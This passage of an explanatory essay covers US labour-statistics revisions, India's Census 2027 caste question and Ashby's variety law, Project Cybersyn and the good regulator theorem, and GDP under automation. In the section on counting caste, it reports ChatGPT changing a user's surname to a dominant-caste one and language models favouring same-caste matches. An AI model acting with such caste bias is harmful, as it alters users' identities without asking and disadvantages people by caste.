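The employer survey has a different weakness, which became a political issue in 2025. BLS publishes its first estimate before many employers have replied. In 2024, about 60 percent of the reports it sought had arrived by the first release and about 90 percent by the third. Each year BLS also checks the estimates against state unemployment insurance records, which cover about 97 percent of jobs. In an example from GAO, the estimate of job growth for July 2023 started at 187,000, fell to 157,000 and then rose to 236,000 as late replies came in, and ended at 148,000 after two annual checks.

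In August 2025 BLS reported weak job growth for July and large downward revisions to earlier months. President Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and accused her, without offering evidence, of manipulating the report (Mutikani, 2026, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*). A year later the Senate voted 51 to 47 to confirm her successor, Brett Matsumoto, a career BLS economist.

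Johnson thinks the figures would be hard to fake. Hundreds of people work on them using published methods, few see the totals before release, and a false number would have to be consistent with the next month's. He worries more about officials cutting the sample, removing questions or ending a series. These changes leave no false number for an outsider to find. The government has already discontinued the survey's supplement on food security.

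Staff losses could have a similar effect without anyone intending it. Between fiscal year 2024 and July 2026, BLS lost 20.5 percent of its employees and the Census Bureau 19.3 percent, according to Pierson and colleagues. The education statistics agency shrank from about 100 people to 12. Most agencies still publish their main figures, though BLS is moving its state-level survey of job openings from monthly to annual publication. The American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025) called for immediate action to halt a "severe decline" in the agencies' ability to do their job. This warning is compatible with Brookings's much less gloomy assessment, because an agency can keep producing sound numbers for some time after losing the people who would repair its surveys.

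### Using records instead of questions

Administrative records, which governments collect in running taxes and benefits, seem like an obvious replacement for surveys because they take no extra time from households and can cover nearly everyone in a programme. Statisticians already use them to correct the job count and have used them to find the income bias. The national accounts, which produce GDP, draw on more than 300 sources, about a third of them private.

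Administrative records contain only the information the agency needed. Unemployment insurance files show who is on a payroll, but they miss most self-employed people and anyone paid in cash. The benefit rolls also omit people who are looking for work but never qualified for benefits or have used them up. If a state tightened its eligibility rules, the number of claimants would fall even if nobody found a job. Finding out whether people are looking for work, or why they stopped, requires a survey. Surveys also give researchers direct measurements for testing models that estimate unemployment from other data.

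Response to Britain's labour force survey dropped below 20 percent, and in October 2023 the country's statistics office suspended the usual figures and turned to experimental estimates that used administrative data. American officials hope to avoid a similar breakdown by letting households answer online. BLS wants to run the online version alongside the existing survey for about 18 months, because people may describe their job search differently on a screen, and the effect of the new questionnaire could be mistaken for a change in the economy. The plan would cost about $60 million a year, and officials told GAO that tight funding might delay it.

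Private data can arrive faster than official statistics, but a payroll company has data only on its clients' employees, and a bank only on its customers. People with irregular work or no bank account are most likely to be missing. A private provider can also change its product, raise the price or keep its methods secret. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes its methods and much of the underlying data, with names removed, so an economist who doubts the unemployment rate can recalculate it.

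## India's caste count and the reduction of variety by categories

The Indian government's 2011 Socio-Economic and Caste Census let people name their caste in their own words, and they gave about 4.67 million different names. The 1931 census, the last to publish a full caste count, listed only 4,147 castes, according to The Indian Express' *How India plans to count caste this time*. The government never released the 2011 caste results. Enumerators are now asking everyone's caste again for Census 2027, and most people will again answer in their own words.

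A caste is a group that people are born into and have traditionally married within, often with a hereditary occupation and a rank relative to other castes. Indian law sorts thousands of these groups into a few categories. The Scheduled Castes are mainly the groups, now often called Dalits, whom other Hindus treated as untouchable. The Scheduled Tribes are indigenous communities. Other Backward Classes (OBCs) are a broad range of other groups that governments consider socially and educationally disadvantaged. Everyone else is in the general category. The central government reserves 15 percent of its jobs and university places for Scheduled Castes, 7.5 percent for Scheduled Tribes and 27 percent for OBCs.

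### How castes responded to the colonial census

British officials counted castes in every census from 1872 to 1931. In 1901 the census commissioner, Herbert Risley, also tried to rank them by their standing in local opinion, and many castes petitioned for a higher place. The petitions that reached the Bengal census office around the 1911 count weighed more than 50 kilograms.

The Indian Express quotes similar examples from the 1931 census report. Herding castes from several regions, including the Ahirs, Goalas and Idaiyans, wanted officials to count them together as Yadavas. Carpenters and smiths asked for common names that implied a high rank. Several castes that had claimed to be Rajputs, a warrior group, in 1921 now claimed to be Brahmans, the priestly rank. In Punjab, 418,789 people declared themselves Ad Dharmis, followers of an "original" Indian religion. This category did not exist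 in 1921. Most came from Dalit leather-working communities. Their literacy rate was more than twice that of other low castes, so educated Dalits probably led the change.

In 1941 officials collected caste details but did not tabulate them, to save money. After independence, Jawaharlal Nehru's government stopped counting castes other than the Scheduled Castes and Tribes.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

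How many of these distinctions does a government need? The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby gave a general answer in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He considered a regulator, meaning anything that acts on a system to keep chosen outcomes within bounds, such as a thermostat or a ministry. A disturbance occurs, the regulator chooses a response, and the two together determine the outcome. Ashby's law of requisite variety sets a minimum on how varied the outcomes will be:

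$$V_O \ge V_D - V_R$$

Here *V* is variety, the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable possibilities, measured in bits. Two possibilities make one bit, four make two and eight make three. The subscripts stand for outcomes, disturbances and the regulator's responses. The law assumes that under any single response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes.

Suppose there are eight disturbances and two responses, A and B, with the outcomes shown as letters.

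| Disturbance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome under response A | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h |
| Outcome under response B | e | f | g | h | a | b | c | d |

If the regulator chooses A for the first four disturbances and B for the rest, only outcomes a, b, c and d occur. Four is the minimum, because with two responses to eight disturbances, the regulator must use the same response for at least four of them, and by assumption those four end differently. In bits, the disturbances have a variety of 3 and the responses a variety of 1, which leaves 2 bits, or four outcomes. Ashby summarized this as "only variety can destroy variety". To get the same outcome every time, the regulator would need eight responses.

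The regulator also has to tell the disturbances apart. Suppose a welfare office has eight remedies, but its files record each case under one of two codes. If staff choose a remedy by the code alone, they will use at most two of them, even if the office adds a ninth, and at least four different outcomes will remain.

Ashby's assumption often fails in practice, because one remedy can work for many problems. A free school lunch feeds a hungry child regardless of why the family is poor. If a response can produce the same outcome for up to *k* disturbances, the minimum falls by a further log₂ *k* bits. With *k* = 2, the minimum in the example drops from four outcomes to two. A government can therefore run a universal pension knowing little more than people's ages, but to run a quota for disadvantaged castes, it must know who belongs to them.

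### What a category discards

Categories on a form reduce the number of distinctions that reach the decision-maker. Cyberneticians, following Stafford Beer, call them variety attenuators. The three ways of recording caste differ greatly in how many distinctions they preserve.

| Record of caste | Distinct entries | Maximum variety |
|---|---|---|
| Free answers, 2011 | about 4,670,000 | 22 bits |
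| Castes listed in 1931 | 4,147 | 12 bits |
| Scheduled Caste, Scheduled Tribe, OBC or other | 4 | 2 bits |

An answer carries this much information on average only if every entry is equally common. If the four legal categories held 17, 9, 44 and 30 percent of the population, the average would be 1.8 bits instead of 2. The free answers fall much further short of their maximum. In a 2021 affidavit to the Supreme Court, the government reported that people in Maharashtra had given 428,677 caste names, although only 494 were officially listed for the state. More than 99 percent of the reported names had fewer than 100 people each.

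Many of the extra names were also different spellings of the same name. The affidavit described enumerators spelling Mappila, the name of a Muslim community in Kerala, in 40 ways, which produced 40 castes. Merging them would lose nothing of value. People may also use different names for the same caste, such as Rajput, Thakur, Singh and Kshatriya.

A free answer can also be too vague to identify a caste. Someone who answers "Verma", a surname, could be a Kayasth, a Kurmi, a Jat or a Sonar. In Bundelkhand, in central India, "Rajput" can refer to the Lodhs, who are an OBC community. Recording these answers exactly doesn't show which caste the person belongs to, and a longer list of names doesn't help if the same name covers two groups that the law treats differently.

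Attenuation does harm when two cases that need different treatment receive the same code, as happens within the category "OBC". A government commission chaired by the retired judge G. Rohini examined central government jobs and university places that had gone to OBC candidates. In 2018 it found that a quarter of OBC communities had received 97 percent of them, while 983 communities had received none. Even an accurate record that someone is OBC doesn't show an official this imbalance. The Scheduled Castes have similar differences among them. In 2024 the Supreme Court allowed states to divide the Scheduled Caste quota among subgroups, which a state can't do fairly if it knows only who belongs to a Scheduled Caste.

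### The question in Census 2027

A cabinet committee approved a caste count in April 2025, and in August 2026 the government published the census form's 40 questions. According to The Indian Express's *No drop-down menu, caste census format to be open-ended*, enumerators choose Scheduled Castes and Tribes from a menu in their app but record any other caste word for word. The Registrar General, who runs the census, had also considered a menu for castes in the Other Backward Classes (OBC).

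The form has no separate OBC column. The opposition politician Vijay Wadettiwar objected that asking for a caste may not establish how many OBCs there are, because states classify communities differently (Firoz, 2026, *The Census 2027 Explained*). Officials could in principle look up each caste in the right state's list and add up the totals. The former chief statistician Pronab Sen would have preferred a single column with four choices: Scheduled Caste, Scheduled Tribe, OBC and other (Ranjan, 2026, *Census 2027*). That would be much easier to tabulate, but it would make differences among OBC communities impossible to study, because officials can't split up broad answers later.

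Officials defend the free question by arguing that the state should not decide who belongs to which caste. Bihar's 2022–23 survey suggests that this concern is real, because whoever writes a list of castes can make a community look larger or smaller. The state used a prepared list, and after it published the results, the opposition politician Sushil Modi complained that the list combined a dozen Yadav sub-castes under one heading but split up fishing communities.

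The government's record weakens this defence. Outlook India's *Caste Census 2027* notes that the government, in its 2021 affidavit, blamed the failed count partly on the lack of a caste registry and called a drop-down menu preferable. An unnamed minister told The Indian Express that the open-ended question would "likely produce 2011-like results" and suggested leaving the opposition, which had demanded the count, to deal with them. The opposition Congress party calls the method deliberately flawed. The minister's remark suggests indifference more than sabotage, and officials tested the form in 16 states and territories before settling on it.

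They also disagreed about whether a usable list existed. The Indian Express' *Note on caste census meeting rewritten after Social Justice Ministry pushback* describes draft minutes of a June 2026 meeting, in which the Registrar General's office wrote that the ministry had no caste list available. Ministry officials regarded the wording as a trap and had it changed to say that the ministry kept one list of 1,258 Scheduled Caste entries and another of nearly 2,483 OBC entries. Neither list covers the general category. Sukhadeo Thorat, who helped analyse caste data in Telangana, told The Indian Express that the government needed only to add a list for that category, and that he expected an error of perhaps 2 or 3 percent. He gave no evidence for that figure.

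On 28 October the Supreme Court declined to order a drop-down list of OBC castes, which it considered a matter of policy, according to Rediff's *SC denies plea on drop-down OBC list in Census 2027*. Door-to-door counting began in Goa, Punjab, Uttar Pradesh and most of Uttarakhand on 1 December, according to Asianet Newsable's *Census 2027 Phase II Field Operations Begin in Four Indian States*. Enumerators had already finished in the snow-bound Himalayan areas and will cover most of the remaining states between 25 January and 28 February 2027. Officials expect compiling and publishing the results to take another two to three years, according to Hindustan Times' *Census 2027 date notified; online enumeration from January 10*.

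### Sorting the answers afterwards

Because census takers have no list of castes to choose from, someone has to match people's answers to castes later. Outlook India reports that the government has promised a "Code Directory" and validation checks, but it apparently had not published the method by late November. Business Standard's *SC seeks census SOPs from Centre, Directorate of Census Operations* reports that on 26 November the Supreme Court gave the government a week to submit its procedures for recording and verifying caste.

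It is unclear whether officials will use AI to match the answers. J. K. Bajaj, a member of the Rohini commission, doubts that AI could repair the data. He also argues that census officials have no legal authority to merge entries once enumerators have recorded them (Nair 2026, *Open-ended caste census could be chaotic; AI cannot fix errors*). If he is right about the law, officials could not legally merge the entries even with better software.

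Bajaj is probably too pessimistic about spelling. A language model, an AI system that can read free text, should match most of the 40 versions of Mappila. It would have much more trouble with "Verma", because that answer does not show which caste the person belongs to. It could guess the caste from the person's village, occupation and parents, all of which enumerators record. But then the government would be assigning people to castes, which officials said they wanted to avoid.

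A person who picks her caste from a list can see the code and object to it, but if an office codes her answer months later, she may never learn whether it counted her as a Kurmi or a Sonar. The form also asks for mobile, voter and national identity (Aadhaar) numbers. Giving these is voluntary, and the law keeps individual returns confidential, but combined with the caste answers they could make a far more sensitive file than a table of castes.

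### Did counting harden caste?

Some scholars argue that the colonial census influenced caste as well as recording it. In an essay written in 1970, the anthropologist Bernard Cohn argued that census officials had to decide what a caste was, and that their questions led educated Indians to treat their own customs as something to define, compare and defend. His student Nicholas Dirks went further in *Castes of Mind* (2001). He argued that people had also identified with villages, temples, sects and kings before British rule, and that British administrators then made caste the main way of describing Indian society, partly through the census.

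The petitions and the Yadava campaign fit this account, and there is some statistical evidence too. A Punjab law that took effect in 1901 put restrictions on members of listed "agricultural tribes" selling farmland to anyone outside the list. In a 2015 paper, the economist Guilhem Cassan compared census returns from before and after the law and found that people had changed their declared caste to qualify. They had a financial reason to do so, so his result does not show that counting alone would have had the same effect.

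Critics reply that caste was well established before the British counted it, though Dirks did not claim that the British had invented it from nothing. The historian Norbert Peabody pointed out that officials in the kingdom of Marwar, in present-day Rajasthan, were listing households by caste around 1660. Susan Bayly, another historian, argued that caste was already becoming more rigid in the eighteenth century, and that Indian rulers, priests and merchants did much to cause this. A 2013 genetic study by Moorjani and colleagues found that Indian populations mixed widely until about 1,900 years ago and then began marrying mostly within their own groups. Genetic evidence can't show what those groups called themselves or how they ranked each other, but it suggests that the barriers to marriage are old.

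Ending the count did not make caste disappear either. In a national survey in 2011–12, only about 5 percent of married women said they had married outside their caste. But quotas kept the legal categories in use, so the survey is not a clean test of whether caste would persist without them. Overall, the evidence supports a narrower claim than Dirks's: official categories changed the names people used and the alliances they formed, especially when land, jobs or status depended on them.

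The dispute has also entered current politics. The RSS, a Hindu nationalist organization close to the governing party, objected to using the existing caste lists because they might entrench a system that British rule had institutionalized. The free-response question addresses that objection for the census form, but quotas will still depend on lists.

### Counting as a condition of redress

People who want the count argue that a government can't correct an inequality it doesn't measure. India has long run its OBC quota without these figures. In 1980 a commission led by the politician B. P. Mandal projected from the 1931 census to estimate that OBCs were 52 percent of the population. A national sample survey in 2004–05 put the figure at about 41 percent.

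A sample can estimate the size of the whole category, but not of small communities within it. In a random sample of 100,000 Indians, a community of 50,000 would have about four members. A full census could count all 50,000 if their answers are given the same code. Such counts would also let officials compare a community's share of jobs with its share of the population, which the Rohini commission could not do reliably.

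Counts can quickly change what people demand. Bihar's survey found that backward classes made up 63 percent of the state's population, and the legislature raised caste-based quotas from 50 to 65 percent of jobs and college places. A court struck down the increase in 2024, so Outlook India is right that new figures would not automatically change reservation policy.

Others can infer caste even if the government refuses to count it. Mint's *Caste census or not, AI systems have already learnt enough*, an opinion article, argues that banks, matrimonial sites and delivery apps already run a "shadow caste census". It describes a researcher who asked ChatGPT to improve a cover letter and found that it had changed his surname to one common among dominant-caste academics. It also cites a 2026 preprint in which five language models rated same-caste matches up to 25 percent higher than inter-caste ones.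 These examples show that the models have learned associations with caste, but not that Indian lenders act on them. To investigate whether they do, a regulator would need some record of caste to compare with the lenders' decisions.

In 2021 the Supreme Court required Maharashtra to show evidence of disadvantage before reserving seats for OBCs on local councils. The state asked the court to make the central government hand over its 2011 caste data. The central government replied with the affidavit calling the data unusable, and the court rejected the request. Yet in 2016 officials had told a parliamentary committee that nearly 99 percent of the individual data on caste and religion was free of errors. Both statements could be true if the millions of stray names covered very few people, but outsiders can't check because the government hasn't released the data.

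## Project Cybersyn and whether a regulator needs a model

In 1971 Chile's government began work on Project Cybersyn (Synco in Spanish), a computer system meant to track factories daily and help manage the industries that President Salvador Allende was nationalizing. The British management consultant Stafford Beer designed it on the principles of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. A well-known theorem in cybernetics holds that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. If this applies to governments, a state that steers its economy well must have a model of the economy somewhere.

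### Running the nationalized factories

By the end of 1971, Allende's government had taken over the major mining companies and 68 other private firms. Eden Medina's *Diseñar la libertad, regular una nación* (2014), a translation of her article *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (2006), describes a public sector that was growing too fast to manage. Workers sometimes seized factories on their own initiative, and fewer than a quarter of the firms expropriated in the government's first year were on its original list. The coalition parties divided the management posts among themselves. Some of their appointees were unqualified or corrupt, and some workers refused to listen to managers from rival parties. Economic statistics took about six months to arrive.

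Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer, held the third-highest post in Corfo, the state development corporation that ran the nationalization. He had read Beer's books, and in July 1971 he wrote to Beer for advice. Beer arrived in November with a plan for five levels of management, loosely based on the human nervous system. Factories would run themselves day to day, and a problem would go up a level only if the people below had failed to solve it. Beer reserved the top level for the president, but by Beer's own account, when he explained this to Allende, Allende leaned back and said, "At last, the people."

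The project could use only one mainframe computer. But the state telecommunications company had 400 telex machines in storage, which the previous government had bought and never installed, as Medina recounts in *Project Cybersyn*, an excerpt from her 2011 book. The team used these machines, which send typed messages over long distances, to connect the factories to Corfo and the computer centre. Each firm was supposed to send its figures daily, and the engineers grew frustrated at having to remind managers to do it.

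Engineers visited the factories, drew a flow chart of production at each one and chose about five indicators for it to report. These could include energy use, raw materials and the share of workers absent, which Beer treated as a measure of "social unease". The indicators left out everything else the managers and workers knew about the factory.

A program called Cyberstride compared each new figure with an acceptable range and with the factory's past figures. It used a Bayesian forecasting method, which considers several explanations and updates how likely each one is as new figures arrive. If a mill that normally makes 100 rolls of cloth a day reported 80, the cause could be a one-day breakdown, a lasting drop or the start of a steady decline. Another 80 the next day would make a lasting drop more likely, while a return to 100 would suggest a breakdown. The program discarded normal figures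 and raised an alert about the others. According to a description cited in Cosma Shalizi's *Project Cybersyn* (2022), a set of notes on Medina's book, officials learned little more from these alerts than "there's something up at the mill".

Under Beer's design, the factory would receive the alert first and have a fixed time to deal with it before Corfo heard. Beer called setting these deadlines "designing freedom". By two differing accounts, the factory did not get this head start in practice. According to Shalizi's notes, the staff alerted the factory, Corfo's telex room and the project's director at the same time. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, remembered sending the results to Corfo without notifying the factory managers at all.

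### What worked and what did not

Cyberstride produced its first printout in March 1972, and by May 1973 the project included more than a hundred firms, or 26.7 percent of the nationalized industries. But the computer was in such demand that delays passed 48 hours, and the team had to move to a less busy machine. Shalizi concludes from Medina's book that the warnings came too late to catch problems early. That gave busy managers little reason to send in their figures on time.

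Beer also wanted an economic simulator so that officials could test policies before adopting them. A team in England built it with Chilean engineers, and they tested it on national statistics. The results were disappointing, which they blamed on old data, and the simulator never got beyond the experimental stage. It came closer than any other part of Cybersyn to being a model of the whole economy, but Shalizi found no mention in the book of any decision-maker consulting it.

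The operations room became the best-known part of the project. It had seven chairs in a circle, surrounded by screens. Beer assumed that the men in the chairs could not type, so the designers gave them large buttons instead of a keyboard. The screens showed slides, and graphic designers drew every chart by hand. The team finished a prototype at the end of 1972, but the government never put it into operation. On 8 September 1973 Allende asked for the room to be moved to the presidential palace. He died three days later in the military coup that also ended the project.

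The telex network, by contrast, proved useful. In October 1972 truck owners began a national strike to halt the economy, and 40,000 truckers stopped work. Flores set up an emergency centre at Corfo with 20 telex machines running at once, and the network carried about 2,000 messages a day. Officials learned which roads were open and where fuel and raw materials were needed. A Corfo official told Medina that the network had allowed the government to coordinate the 200 trucks whose drivers remained loyal to it.

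The government survived, though it had to bring senior military officers into the cabinet. Shalizi points out that its use of the telex machines seems not to have relied on Cyberstride or cybernetic principles, and that telegrams would have worked too. He is probably right that the computer contributed nothing. But the telex network was already installed, and the government couldn't easily have built one when it had to reroute trucks within hours.

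In *Networked Information and Industrial Output*, Sebastian Edwards (2026) tried to measure the telex network's effect on production. The strike cut industrial output by about 9 percent. Using monthly data for twenty sectors, Edwards estimated how badly the loss of trucking should have hurt each one. The four sectors the government had prioritized did an average of 17 index points better than predicted. The gap between priority sectors and the rest was larger than 90 percent of the gaps he got by assigning the priority label at random, so it could still be due to chance. The priority sectors also tended to have state-owned firms, simple supply chains and military help with distribution, so it is hard to say how much the network contributed. In food and beverages, where coordination mattered most, priority status made no measurable difference.

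After the strike, Corfo used the network to compile a daily report on production, transport and bottlenecks, which staff delivered to the palace by hand until September 1973. Its data were only a few days old, a large improvement on waiting six months, but faster figures could not bring in foreign credit or stop inflation. Flores, who had become economy minister, came to doubt that technology could do much about Chile's crisis. Beer became more ambitious and wanted to extend the system to distribution and consumption. He also argued that workers should model their own factories because they knew them best. In practice, engineers had done the modelling, and workers had little chance to read or correct the results.

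### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. The theorem stated in the title seemed to justify Beer's interest in models. It concerns how a regulator's responses must relate to the system, whereas Ashby's law of requisite variety concerns how many responses the regulator needs.

Suppose a warehouse has too much of a product (+1), the right amount (0) or too little (−1). The manager can remove a unit, do nothing or add a unit. The outcome *z* is the stock *s* plus her response *r*:

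$$z = s + r$$

She keeps the outcome at zero only if she always chooses *r* = −*s*.

| Stock | Response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Glut (+1) | −1 | 0 |
| Balance (0) | 0 | 0 |
| Shortage (−1) | +1 | 0 |

Each level of stock then has exactly one response, so her response is a function of the stock. Someone who saw only her orders could also work out the stock level. Her behaviour is a model of the warehouse in Conant and Ashby's sense.

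Now suppose her report says only "shortage" or "no shortage". She can still add a unit whenever there is a shortage. But when the report says "no shortage", she can't tell a glut from a balance. If she does nothing, any glut remains, and if she removes a unit, she turns a balance into a shortage. If the three conditions are equally common, she can achieve zero at most two times in three, and tossing a coin to decide doesn't improve those odds. Corfo officials had a similar problem when an alert showed that something was wrong at a mill but not what to do about it.

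In their proof, Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcomes, which is zero when the outcome is always the same and grows as outcomes become more varied. Suppose that in some condition the regulator chooses at random between two responses that lead to different outcomes. It could lower the entropy by always choosing the response whose outcome is already more common overall. So the best regulator never randomizes between responses with different outcomes. It might still alternate between responses with the same outcome, but this has no benefit, and Conant and Ashby dismissed such regulators as unnecessarily complex. The remaining regulators have one response for each condition of the system.

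This is much less than the title suggests. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) notes that the theorem doesn't cover every good regulator, as the mathematician John Baez and the AI researcher John Wentworth had already done in blog posts. Critics also object that the proof shows only that the best policy is deterministic, meaning that the same condition always gets the same response. Doing nothing is deterministic too. If a wholesaler collects every surplus from the warehouse and makes up every shortage overnight, the manager's best policy is to leave the stock alone. By the theorem's definition, this policy counts as a model of the stock, even though her orders contain no information about it.

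The manager in the example also sees the stock directly, so she doesn't have to remember or infer anything. Her table of three responses is therefore not a model of the kind the tax office in the toy economy needed to work out informal income it never saw.

### Attempts to repair it

Control engineers have a stricter result called the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published for linear systems in 1976. Suppose thieves take 10 units from the warehouse every week without the manager knowing. If she orders half of whatever is missing each week, the stock settles at 20 units below target, where her order of 10 units matches the loss. To get back to the target, she also needs a standing order, which she raises a little whenever stock is short and lowers whenever there is too much. The standing order settles at 10 units, and the shortage disappears.

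Like the theft, the standing order now stays the same from week to week. If the thefts rose and fell with the seasons, the manager would need a standing order that did so too. In general, a feedback controller must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance if it is to remove such an error completely and keep doing so when the system's own characteristics change slightly. That copy is a real model, but only of the disturbance. The manager doesn't need to know how the warehouse works or that anyone is stealing from it.

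Virgo and colleagues drop most of these assumptions but use a looser idea of a model. They consider an agent and an environment that both follow fixed, deterministic rules. The agent is a good regulator if, from some starting point, the two together always stay within a set of acceptable conditions. Suppose a clerk's card reads either "order" or "wait", and as long as conditions stay acceptable, it reads "order" only when the shelf is less than half full. An observer can treat "order" as the clerk's belief that the shelf is less than half full. Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can always assign beliefs to a good regulator in this way, and that these beliefs change consistently as the agent acts and receives new information. Every good regulator can therefore be *interpreted* as having a model.

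But the observer decides what counts as the agent, what it is trying to do and how it does it. Even a doorstop can count as having a model. It has only one internal state, so the observer gives it a single, unchanging belief that things are as they should be. Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change as she searches for clues and questions witnesses. They also reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that anyone designing a regulator should begin by building a model.

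Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove something more substantial about agents that can pursue many different goals. They assume that the environment has a finite number of conditions, that the agent sees them fully and can get from any one to any other, and that the probabilities of what happens next never change. The agent must be able to complete sequences of up to *n* smaller goals, with a success rate no more than a fraction δ below the best possible. An outsider who knows what the agent would do for each goal can then estimate the probability *P* that an action has a given result, with an error of at most

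$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If *P* is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 for an agent that can handle sequences of 11 goals, and at most 0.07 for one that can handle 101. The outsider gets the estimate by offering the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and seeing which it pursues. A planner could similarly reveal how reliable she thinks a supplier is by betting on whether it will deliver on time more than 60 times out of 100. If she bets on more than 60 but against more than 70, she expects a figure between the two.

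The proof fails for agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Even a perfect agent of that kind need not reveal anything about the probabilities. So the need for a model seems to come from having to do many different things over many steps. Richens and colleagues show that a capable agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct a model of its environment, but not that the agent stores this model in a form anyone could read directly.

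Giulio Ruffini's *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) measures regulation by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce a system's output. Ruffini proves that if a regulator makes the output much simpler than it would otherwise have been, the regulator and the system probably have a lot of information in common. The result is probabilistic, so a particular regulator could still succeed while having little information in common with the system.

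The result by Richens and colleagues is the most relevant of these to government, because governments have many goals and pursue them over years. But its assumptions fit governments badly, because officials see only part of a society and people change their behaviour in response to policy, as French householders did when they bricked up their windows.

### Hayek and the planners

Even if a government steers its economy well, none of these theorems shows that the necessary model is in a ministry. In the framework of Virgo and colleagues, the observer decides what counts as part of the regulator. If the regulator is the ministry alone, its model may be almost as trivial as the doorstop's. If it also includes all the firms and households that respond to the ministry, the model includes everything they collectively know, and no official can read it.

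The economist Friedrich Hayek made a similar point in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued that much of the knowledge an economy depends on concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place". One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by filling ships that would otherwise sail half empty. Such knowledge changes constantly, and it can't enter official statistics because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in place or quality. A central planner who relies on statistics therefore lacks it.

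Hayek thought prices solved this problem. If a tin mine fails or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price rises. Manufacturers use less tin, and some switch to substitutes, without needing to know why it has become scarce. Hayek compared prices to a telecommunications system in which each producer has to watch only a few pointers. Cybersyn also used a few indicators, but they went from the factories to Corfo, where somebody had to decide what to do.

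Socialist economists had already proposed a way to do without Hayek's markets in factories and machinery. In the 1930s Oskar Lange argued that a planning board could set the prices of such goods by trial and error, raising the price of any product that ran short and lowering the price of any that piled up. Managers would follow simple rules for keeping costs down and choosing how much to produce. Like the warehouse manager, the board would need to know only whether there was a glut, a balance or a shortage. Lange went further in *The Computer and the Market*, an essay published in 1967, after his death. He wrote that an electronic computer could solve the necessary equations in less than a second, and that this made the market look like an outdated calculating device.

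Lange's reply works fairly well against the claim that planning involves too many calculations, and computers have since made it stronger. It works less well against Hayek's claim about knowledge. Hayek objected that a board could not set separate prices for goods made to order, such as specialized machinery, or change them as fast as conditions changed. He also argued that nobody knows the lowest cost of making something until competitors have tried to find it. Shalizi notes that Cybersyn's software would run easily on a phone today. But engineers would still have to choose the indicators, and the software could analyse only what managers reported.

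Beer agreed with Hayek about local knowledge more than their politics might suggest, since Beer meant factories to solve most of their own problems. When an alert came in, managers and officials had to find another supplier or repair the fault themselves. Cybersyn was never a full planning system, so its record is poor evidence about whether one could work, though Shalizi calls Cybersyn a "non-starter" as a replacement for markets.

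Prices also leave out important information. German foresters could not learn about the insects and fungi in their soil from the price of timber. During a strike, high food prices may attract trucks, but the trucks will go to the people who can pay most, not the hungriest. A government can correct some of these failures without learning everything that firms know. If it taxes each tonne of pollution, factories that can cut their emissions cheaply will do so, and the government has to measure the emissions but not each factory's costs. It can also work through people who know what it doesn't, like the city chiefs in Kananga who knew which households were likely to pay their property tax.

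A government that steers in these ways depends on people whose knowledge it can't inspect. Before October 1972, Chile's private truckers moved goods around the country, and officials had little need to know which roads they took or who was waiting for fuel. When the truckers went on strike, the government had to find this out by telex.

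## National accounts when work is automated

Governments that leave most decisions to markets still want to know how the whole economy is doing. Their main measure is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces for final use in a quarter or a year. GDP condenses millions of transactions into one number, which can stay the same while machines take over the work and their owners take most of the income.

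### Three routes to one number

Statisticians can calculate GDP by adding up each firm's value added, meaning its sales minus what it bought from other firms. They can also add up what final buyers spend, including exports but not imports, or the incomes people earn from production, mainly wages and profits. The three totals should agree, because every dollar a buyer spends on domestic production becomes somebody's income. In practice they differ slightly, because they come from different tax records and surveys, and response rates for some of the surveys are falling.

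Suppose households pay an accounting firm 200 dollars. The firm spends 20 on software, pays 140 in wages and keeps 40 as profit. The software company pays 10 in wages and keeps 10. The accounting firm then replaces most of its staff with an AI service that costs 60. It now pays 30 in wages and keeps 110, while the AI company pays 10 in wages and keeps 50.

| | Before | After, domestic AI | After, imported AI |
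|---|---|---|---|
| Value added | 180 + 20 = 200 | 140 + 60 = 200 | 140 |
| Final spending less imports | 200 | 200 | 200 − 60 = 140 |
| Wages + profits | 150 + 50 = 200 | 40 + 160 = 200 | 30 + 110 = 140 |

With a domestic AI company, GDP is 200 both before and after automation, although wages fall from 150 to 40. The fall in wages appears in the income column of the accounts but not in the GDP total.

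GDP also leaves out most unpaid work at home, such as cooking and caring for one's own children. The economist Arthur Pigou noted that if a man marries his housekeeper and stops paying her, national income falls. Unpaid work has no price, so statisticians would have to guess one to include it. Researchers at the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles American GDP, estimated that counting household production would have raised GDP by 26 percent in 2010.

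### What Kuznets warned about

In June 1932, nearly three years into the Depression, the US Senate asked the Department of Commerce to estimate national income. The economist Simon Kuznets led the work, and his report of January 1934 showed that national income had fallen by about half between 1929 and 1932. In the same report he warned that a nation's welfare could "scarcely be inferred" from such a figure. The total did not show who received the income, or how hard and unpleasant the work behind it had been.

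Kuznets later argued for leaving out spending that did people no good, including armaments and much advertising. But during the war, officials in London and Washington needed to know how much the economy could produce for the military and how much that would leave for civilians, so they counted tanks like any other output. The United Nations published an international standard, the System of National Accounts, in 1953, and most countries now follow some version of it.

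### The accountant and the AI service

To find out whether an economy produced more or only charged more, statisticians divide spending by a price index:

$$\text{real output} = \frac{\text{spending}}{\text{price index}}$$

Suppose a household used to pay an accountant 200 dollars for its tax return and now pays 20 dollars for an AI service. If statisticians treat this as the same service at a tenth of the price, the price index falls from 1 to 0.1, and real output is 20 divided by 0.1, or 200 dollars, the same as before. If they don't link the two prices, the accountant's service drops out of the index and the AI service enters as a new product with no earlier price. The index stays at 1, so real output falls by 90 percent.

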